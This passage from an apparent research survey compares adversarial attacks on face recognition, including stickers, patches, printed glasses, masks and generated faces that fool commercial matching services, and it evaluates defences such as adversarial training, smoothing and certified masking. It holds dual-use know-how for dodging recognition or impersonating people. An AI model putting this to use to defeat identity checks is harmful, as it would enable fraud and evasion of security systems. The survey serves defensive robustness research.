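Attacks on the FaceNet gallery search succeeded most often on CelebA, at 80.03% for dodging and 58.82% for impersonation. Wei and colleagues conclude that the gallery search is more robust in most cases, whereas Tong and colleagues found the opposite. The difference is large only for dodging on LFW, and the gallery search was less robust for impersonation on CelebA.

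The impersonation rates also come from tests that were unusually easy for the attacker. In the classifier tests, the target was always the person the system already ranked second, and the gallery tests apparently used the same rule. A randomly chosen target would be much harder to impersonate. The gallery search had no acceptance threshold either, so it accepted the nearest face as a match, however dissimilar it was.

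Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, developed the idea further. They had noticed that the positions where a sticker works form clusters, and that these clusters are similar across networks. Their method learns the clusters on one network and uses them to guide the search on another. They describe their attacks as impersonation but count any wrong identity as a success, so their results are dodging rates. On LFW, the version that adjusts the whole distribution of positions gave these results alongside the 2021 method:

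| Network | New method, classifier | New method, gallery | 2021 method, classifier | 2021 method, gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 83.0% | 56.1% | 42.2% | 48.8% |
| ArcFace | 53.2% | 59.5% | 43.7% | 35.4% |
| CosFace | 65.5% | 60.7% | 61.6% | 42.9% |

With the new method, the gallery search was much more robust than the classifier on FaceNet, slightly more robust on CosFace and less robust on ArcFace. The method had learned its clusters on FaceNet, which may have inflated its results there. A more troubling result is that the 2021 method, when repeated on FaceNet, fooled the classifier less often than the gallery search, although it had fooled the classifier far more often in the original study. Which system is more robust evidently depends on details of the experiment such as the sticker, the training of the final layer and the search.

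The choice of gallery pictures could also affect the order. In 2023, Wei and colleagues built the gallery from all the photographs in the collection, apparently including those they attacked. An attacked picture then has to become less similar to its own unaltered copy than to somebody else's face. This is harder than doing the same with a photograph of the person taken on another day, so attacks would probably succeed more often against a real gallery. The classifiers had a similar advantage. About three in ten LFW photographs are the only picture of that person, and a classifier could only have learned to identify that person from the photograph used in the test.

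#### Stickers in front of a camera

Both studies tested real stickers. In 2021, Wei and colleagues filmed people turning their heads and reported results for nine of them against three classifiers. The attack succeeded in 82% to 98% of video frames. When the search did not account for how a sticker bends on a curved cheek, the rate dropped to between 33% and 60%.

The 2023 study by Wei and colleagues includes the more relevant test, because it used a gallery search. They added a volunteer's photograph to the CelebA gallery and stuck the patch on the volunteer's face. The system gave a wrong name in 85% of pictures taken from the front, 79% with the head turned 15 degrees, and 57% at 30 degrees. The rate was 60% to 63% when the researchers varied the distance or the lighting. The patches therefore work outside a digital test, although one volunteer is too few to estimate how often.

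### Commercial matching services

The commercial service in the sticker study resisted more attacks than the open FaceNet model but still failed often. Wei and colleagues suggest that defences such as image compression explain the difference. This test used the full LFW and CelebA galleries, whereas the service in the 2016 Face++ test was trained to recognise only ten people.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, attacked matching services from Amazon and Tencent by generating new faces rather than altering photographs. Each generated face has a chosen attribute, such as a different sex from the target's, and looks like somebody else to a person, but the service still matches it to the target.

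The method relies on the shape of the embedding space. Kim and colleagues argue that faces with a common attribute fill a lower-dimensional sphere within the larger sphere of all embeddings. If the smaller sphere spans $k$ of the $d$ dimensions, the closest point on it to a random embedding has an expected squared cosine similarity of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\right] = \frac{k}{d}$$

With 100 of 512 dimensions, the typical similarity is about $\sqrt{100/512} = 0.44$, or an angle of 64°. Many face networks accept pairs up to about 70° apart, so by this estimate the smaller sphere usually contains a face that has the chosen attribute and matches the target. A stricter threshold requires more dimensions. For a similarity threshold $\tau$, the attacker needs about $d\tau^2$, which is 60 at 70° and 128 at 60°.

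To locate the point for one target, the attacker has the service compare the target's picture with 100 prepared faces and uses the confidence scores it returns. No comparison depends on the result of another, so the queries don't show the repeated trial and error that might alert an operator to an attack. Beforehand, the service must also compare the prepared faces with each other, which takes another several thousand comparisons but only has to be done once for all targets.

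Amazon's service accepts matches with a confidence of at least 0.80 by default, and Amazon recommends a threshold of 0.99 for law enforcement. The table shows how often the generated face both matched the target and had the chosen sex. The ranges cover male and female faces made with the more successful of two image generators.

| Targets | Scores from the service | Success at 0.80 | Success at 0.99 |
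|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Not used | 24% to 48% | 2% to 7% |
| LFW | Used | 86% to 91% | 5% to 6% |
| FairFace | Not used | at most 0.01% | 0% |
| FairFace | Used | 91% to 94% | 12% to 14% |

In a smaller comparison on celebrity photographs, which also included attributes of race, the method succeeded 92% to 99% of the time at the default threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the success rate to between 9% and 41%.

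Without scores from the service, the method worked on a good share of LFW pictures but almost never on FairFace, a collection of mostly non-white faces. Kim and colleagues found the same gap when they used ordinary PGD for dodging attacks on an open network. Attacks computed on one network transferred to another for 87.6% of LFW pictures but only 5.3% of FairFace pictures, though 99.8% succeeded on the first network for both collections. They attribute the gap to training collections made up mostly of white faces, which leave networks less consistent with one another on other faces. Transfer rates measured on LFW may therefore be far too high for other populations.

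Kim and colleagues also report that generated profile pictures passed face verification on several dating apps, but give no success rate for those tests.

### Thresholds and targets

The success rates in these studies look alike but answer different questions.

| Study | What the system compares | Acceptance threshold | Target of an impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, open-set | Two photographs | One false match in 1,000 pairs | A random other person |
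| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | A photograph with a whole gallery | None | Apparently the second-ranked person |
| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | A photograph with a whole gallery | None | No chosen target |
| Kim and colleagues | Two photographs | Confidence of 0.80 or 0.99 | The person in a given photograph |
| Claudel and colleagues | Two embeddings | Not stated | A given other person |

The 2026 patches achieved impersonation in 54% of attempts on ResNet50 and 27% on FaceNet, but these rates are hard to interpret because the threshold is missing. ResNet50 gave random strangers an average similarity of 0.68, so a threshold of 0.60 would have accepted most of them without any patch. The patched faces averaged 0.77, and the 54% success rate suggests that the threshold was close to that. On FaceNet the patched faces averaged only 0.48 and 27% succeeded, so the threshold was probably somewhat higher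 than 0.48. These rough estimates assume that the similarities are spread evenly around their averages. Without the false match rate at each threshold, the two percentages aren't enough to tell which network was easier to fool.

The rates of 58.82% for cartoon stickers and 27% for a generated patch on FaceNet also don't show that the stickers work better, because the patches had a harder task. The stickers only had to make the second-ranked person the nearest face, however weak the match. The patches had to bring the picture close enough to count as a match with someone whom FaceNet initially scored as no more similar than a stranger.

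## Which defences lower attack success, and at what cost?

Training a face classifier on pictures altered by an attack can make it much harder to fool, but mostly protects against the kind of attack used in training. A classifier that resists faint noise over the whole face may still fail when someone wears glasses printed with an adversarial pattern. This training also takes longer, and the classifier often makes more errors on ordinary photographs.

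### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on clean pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the most damaging allowed version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is a dodging attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the picture the attack produced. Ordinary training has little left to correct because Anna's clean photograph already has a low loss, whereas the attacked version produces a larger error for training to correct.

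Nobody can find the most harmful perturbation of each training image exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a seven-step attack makes training take roughly eight times as much computation. Since PGD can miss harmful perturbations, the trained network isn't guaranteed to resist every perturbation of the allowed size.

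Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained a classifier to recognise ten people from the VGGFace collection and tested it on 470 pictures. In one version of adversarial training, they started with a small perturbation limit and doubled it in stages. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that could change the whole picture.

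| Final limit in training | No attack | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.94% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 97.45% | 46.60% | 5.11% |
| 8/255 | 96.17% | 69.36% | 9.57% |
| 16/255 | 90.64% | 73.62% | 35.96% |
| 32/255 | 80.85% | 63.82% | 43.62% |

Adversarial training with perturbations up to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points and protected nearly three quarters of the answers from attack at 8/255. Doubling the limit again, to 32/255, lowered clean accuracy by another 10 points and helped only against the stronger attack.

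### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing leaves the network's design alone and changes how it reaches an answer. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier reports the name that $f$ would give most often after random noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The system adds fresh noise to each of many copies of the photograph, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 copies, so each identification needed 1,000 runs of the network. They also added noise to the training pictures, because an ordinary classifier performs poorly on noisy ones.

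The vote brings a guarantee that PGD training lacks. If Anna wins a share $p$ of the votes, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ can lower her share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$ at worst, where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. She therefore keeps a majority as long as

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If the winning answer gets 99% of the votes, no perturbation shorter than 2.33 can change it when $\sigma = 1$, and none shorter than 0.58 can when $\sigma = 0.25$. More noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the face. In the ten-person test, clean accuracy fell from 98.51% at $\sigma = 0.25$ to 92.97% at $\sigma = 1$. Against PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3, the version with the most noise was still 82.98% accurate, compared with 3.19% for the undefended classifier.

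### Why the glasses still work

Both defences did well against the attacks they were designed for. Wu and colleagues then tested them against the eyeglass attack of Sharif and colleagues, giving the attacker full access to the defended networks. They simulated the frames digitally, covering 6.5% of the picture as in 2016, and counted the attack as successful if the network gave any wrong name.

No version of PGD training was very robust to attacks of more than 20 steps. The most robust version, trained at 8/255 without the gradual increase, was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks and less than 70% accurate with no attack. (The paper reports the latter as a drop of about 20%, but from 98.94% it is at least 28 points.) The gradual version kept more of its clean accuracy but was less robust to the glasses. Smoothing did worse still, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks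 and often close to zero under strong ones.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose Anna's lead over Beth is a weighted sum of the colour values, the sizes of the weights add up to 1, and her lead on the clean photograph is 10. Changing every value by 8 steps can reduce her lead by at most 8, however the weights are distributed, so she stays ahead. Now suppose the attacker changes only the glasses frames, but by 120 steps. If the weights are spread evenly, the frames hold 6.5% of them, and Anna loses 7.8 and stays ahead. If the classifier puts half its weight on the area around the eyes, where the frames sit, she loses 60 and falls behind Beth, even though this classifier is just as safe against the faint noise.

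The perturbation is too long for smoothing's guarantee, which covers an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.33. The frames contain about 9,800 colour values, and changing each by half the colour range gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 49, more than twenty times that distance.

Wu and colleagues considered whether training against bounded noise was too difficult for the network to learn from. The good results against that noise are evidence against this, and the researchers conclude that the defences were designed for the wrong kind of attack.

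### Training on adversarial rectangles

Their own defence keeps the two nested problems but changes the set of allowed perturbations. The training attack may place one rectangle anywhere in the picture and fill it with a harmful pattern. Real glasses and stickers also make large changes in a small part of the picture, although they aren't single rectangles.

Finding the worst position and the worst pattern together would take too long, so the attack first slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture, five pixels at a time, and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then runs PGD inside that rectangle, where each colour value may change by up to half the colour range. A faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and tries only those. For faces, the rectangles measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, each covering about a tenth of the picture.

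This training lowered the face classifier's accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, from 98.94% to between 97.45% and 98.72%, depending on the rectangle and the search. Against the glasses, the retrained classifiers were far more accurate than those with either older defence. Tong and colleagues later put the improvement at 80%, presumably in percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also tested square patches meant to make the classifier give one chosen name. They computed each patch on 27 pictures and placed it at random positions on other pictures. The table gives the share of people the classifier still named correctly.

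| Training | No patch | Patch covers 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 80.69% | 41.21% | 19.41% | 9.76% | 5.75% |
| PGD, up to 16/255 | 94.15% | 48.26% | 34.38% | 28.85% | 23.54% | 19.02% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 1$ | 98.83% | 61.99% | 36.26% | 33.80% | 24.68% | 16.02% |
| Rectangles, 100 × 50 | 99.30% | 98.72% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
| Rectangles, 70 × 70 | 99.41% | 98.37% | 97.29% | 96.53% | 63.23% | 44.14% |

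Against the smallest patch, these versions of PGD training and smoothing did worse than no defence. Rectangle training stayed effective against patches much larger than those used in training, but its accuracy collapsed when the patch covered a quarter of the image.

Training on 100 × 50 rectangles gave no protection against faint noise. When PGD could change each pixel of the face by up to 4/255, the trained classifier identified 1.06% of people correctly. At 8/255 it identified none correctly, the same as a classifier without the defence.

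#### Stickers on stop signs

The defences ranked in a different order in the same comparison on traffic signs. Wu and colleagues used a network that distinguishes 16 kinds of sign and simulated stickers on 40 photographs of stop signs, so each photograph accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Training | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | Stop signs, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
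| Ordinary | 98.69% | 42.5% | 25% |
| PGD, up to 16/255 | 96.95% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 98.22% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, faster search | 95.82% | 85% | 84% |

Smoothing clearly beat PGD training on the signs, although it was the weaker of the two against the glasses on faces. Rectangle training was again the best defence, but it lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points on the signs, compared with at most 1.5 on the faces. A sign is only 32 pixels wide in these pictures, so a rectangle may hide most of its symbol. Results on signs don't reliably predict how defences will rank on faces or how much clean accuracy each will lose.

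### Face masks defeat most of the retrained networks

Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, two of the three inventors of rectangle training, later helped to test it more widely. Tong and colleagues used it to retrain their five 100-person classifiers, then tried to dodge recognition with simulated glasses, stickers and face masks.

Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. On the fifth, FaceNet, the defence cut their success rate from 100% to 24%, but it did much less against glasses and stickers. With the defence, VGGFace was more than 70% accurate against glasses and stickers but resisted masks poorly. The defence was first tested on a VGG network against glasses, which is one of the combinations where it works well.

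Tong and colleagues attribute the failures to the type of perturbation and the network's architecture, but the perturbation's size may matter too. The mask's colour grid measures 160 by 80 pixels, about a quarter of the picture, before the software fits it to the face, while the stickers cover about 20%. In the earlier patch test, accuracy fell steeply between those two sizes. Training on larger rectangles would show whether size explains the result for VGGFace, although it would also hide more of each face and probably reduce clean accuracy further. Size can't be the whole explanation, because FaceNet resisted the largest covering best.

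Rectangle-based training also failed to stop dodging in the near-infrared study, though it made impersonation harder. That study used gallery matching and different networks, so its result doesn't contradict the success on ten people, but it is a reason not to expect the same success elsewhere.

### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look strong because the attacker prepared for a different network. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in face-matching networks trained to resist edits that change a person's apparent age, pose or lighting.

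The BoundStyle attack finds the image-generator settings that reproduce a photograph, then changes them within a fixed limit until the face no longer matches another picture of the same person. A complete attack takes about eight seconds per picture, too long to repeat throughout training, so the defence trains on a three-step version. It also adds PGD noise to the edited faces, because some attacks hide faint noise behind the visible edit.

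The table shows how often one ResNet still matched two pictures of the same person when the attacker knew the network and the defence. StyleAT did not use the DiffPrivate attack in training. A larger budget allows a larger edit.

| Photographs | Attack and budget | No defence | Rectangle training | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 69.4% | 84.3% |
| LFW | BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 35.4% | 50.7% |
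| LFW | DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 42.6% | 47.2% |
| VGGFace | BoundStyle, 2 | 59.6% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| VGGFace | BoundStyle, 3 | 34.6% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
| VGGFace | DiffPrivate, 6 | 17.4% | 16.1% | 18.1% |

StyleAT gained 11 to 14 points on LFW. On VGGFace it gained 6 points at the smaller budget and almost nothing at the larger ones, where a 0.7-point improvement is one pair out of 156. Rectangle training made the network slightly easier to fool with BoundStyle. At the largest budgets, people also found the edited faces much harder to match, so some of the network's errors there are ones people would make too.

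Accuracy on clean images did not fall. The main drawback was the computation required. Each network took about four days on eight graphics processors, and preparing the training pictures took a further nine processor-days.

StyleAT helped much less when the attacker knew about the defence. On a second network, RepVGG, tested with the LFW pictures, DiffPrivate at its largest budget reduced accuracy to 38.0% without a defence. StyleAT raised this to 88.9% when the attacker had prepared on the undefended network, but only to 50.0% when the attacker had prepared on the defended one, so more than three quarters of the gain disappeared.

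### Masks that come with a guarantee

PatchCleanser, a defence against patch attacks, can prove its answer correct whatever the attacker knows, provided the patch fits inside a mask of a chosen size. It places the mask at many positions over the picture and classifies each masked copy, and at least one of the masks covers the whole patch.

Suppose Anna's photograph contains a patch that makes the classifier label it "Beth". Most masked copies still show the patch and are labelled "Beth", but the copy that hides it is labelled "Anna". To settle the disagreement, the system adds a second mask to that copy, trying each position in turn. The first mask already hides the patch, so a good classifier still labels every version "Anna", and the system accepts that label. The proof requires that the classifier recognise Anna's clean photograph under every pair of masks.

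According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and could guarantee a correct answer for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

Saxena and Verma (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that the guarantee held for only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs when the classifier had ordinary training, because one mask can hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Training on pictures covered by pairs of masks raised the share from 4.8% to 60.0% for one network. That network was right 85.7% of the time under actual patches. This is higher than the guaranteed share because a real patch doesn't exploit every weakness that the proof has to rule out.

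Neither test used faces, and glasses would be a difficult case. A rectangular mask that covers the frames also covers both eyes, so the classifier would have to recognise Anna with her eyes and a second region the size of the mask hidden. Training on masked faces might make this possible for ten people who look different, but it would be much harder for lookalikes.

Kim and colleagues mention a face recognition network with a different guarantee, a proven bound on the perturbations it can withstand. Such a bound covers altered versions of a given photograph, but not the attack Kim and colleagues developed, which generates a new face.

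### Filters, alignment and detectors

Some defences leave the network unchanged and alter the picture first, for example by blurring or compressing it. Shapira and colleagues tried several filters, as well as DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a generator to restore it. The filters raised accuracy by up to 31.5 points against the DiffPrivate attack, and DiffPure raised it by up to 36.6. Against BoundStyle, the filters raised accuracy by at most 6 points, and DiffPure lowered it by up to 6. The attacker was unaware of the defence in all these tests, so even the better figures are likely to be optimistic.

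In one study, face alignment made a standard attack less successful but gave no protection against an attacker who allowed for it. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, studied perturbations that people add to their own photographs to avoid recognition. A standard attack succeeded in 54.8% of attempts when the test fed the whole photograph to the network. The same files succeeded in only 24.4% when the system first detected, aligned and cropped the face, as real systems do. Much of the drop came from resampling, which disturbed the fine pattern of the noise. When the researchers included the alignment step in the attack's calculations, the success rate rose to 74.6%, even though the attacker had no access to the weights of the tested network.

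A detector is meant to recognise attacked pictures instead of repairing them. The detector in the 2019 eyeglass study failed almost completely against a generator trained to fool it. Shapira and colleagues also object that a correct alarm still leaves the person in the picture unidentified. Harmless edits, such as beauty filters, will also set off some alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures, as in the trapdoor experiments, an entrance with 1,000 genuine visitors a day will have about 50 false alarms.

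Kilany and Mahfouz describe combining detection with repair, so that the system repairs only the pictures the detector flags. This spares genuine users the errors that repair can introduce, but an attacker who evades the detector also avoids the repair.

### What an acceptance threshold can do

A threshold is the easiest of these defences to apply, because the operator can change it without retraining. It works against impersonation, though two of the six impersonations with printed glasses in 2016 still passed the threshold in every picture.

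Parlayıcı and colleagues show why it matters to set the threshold correctly. Ten of the thirteen face-privacy methods they examined use the same four thresholds, one for each of four networks, which should accept about 1% of pairs of different people as matches. The thresholds accepted roughly that share on aligned faces but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs, because the networks rate different people as more similar when the pictures have similar backgrounds and framing.

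When researchers reran two published impersonation attacks, raising the thresholds to give a true 1% false acceptance rate cut the success rates from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%, with the attacks and networks unchanged. The same correction makes dodging easier.

Changing the threshold can't undo a dodging attack on an identity classifier, because no setting makes the system report Anna while Beth scores higher. In a one-to-one check, however, if Anna's similarity to her stored picture falls to 0.35, lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 would let the system recognise her again. It would also admit more strangers and make impersonation easier.

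At a staffed entrance, a guard can ask a rejected person to take off their glasses and try again, though this delays genuine visitors. When a system searches a crowd for wanted people, it should reject nearly everyone who passes because they aren't on the list, so a rejection doesn't alert the operator to a possible attack.
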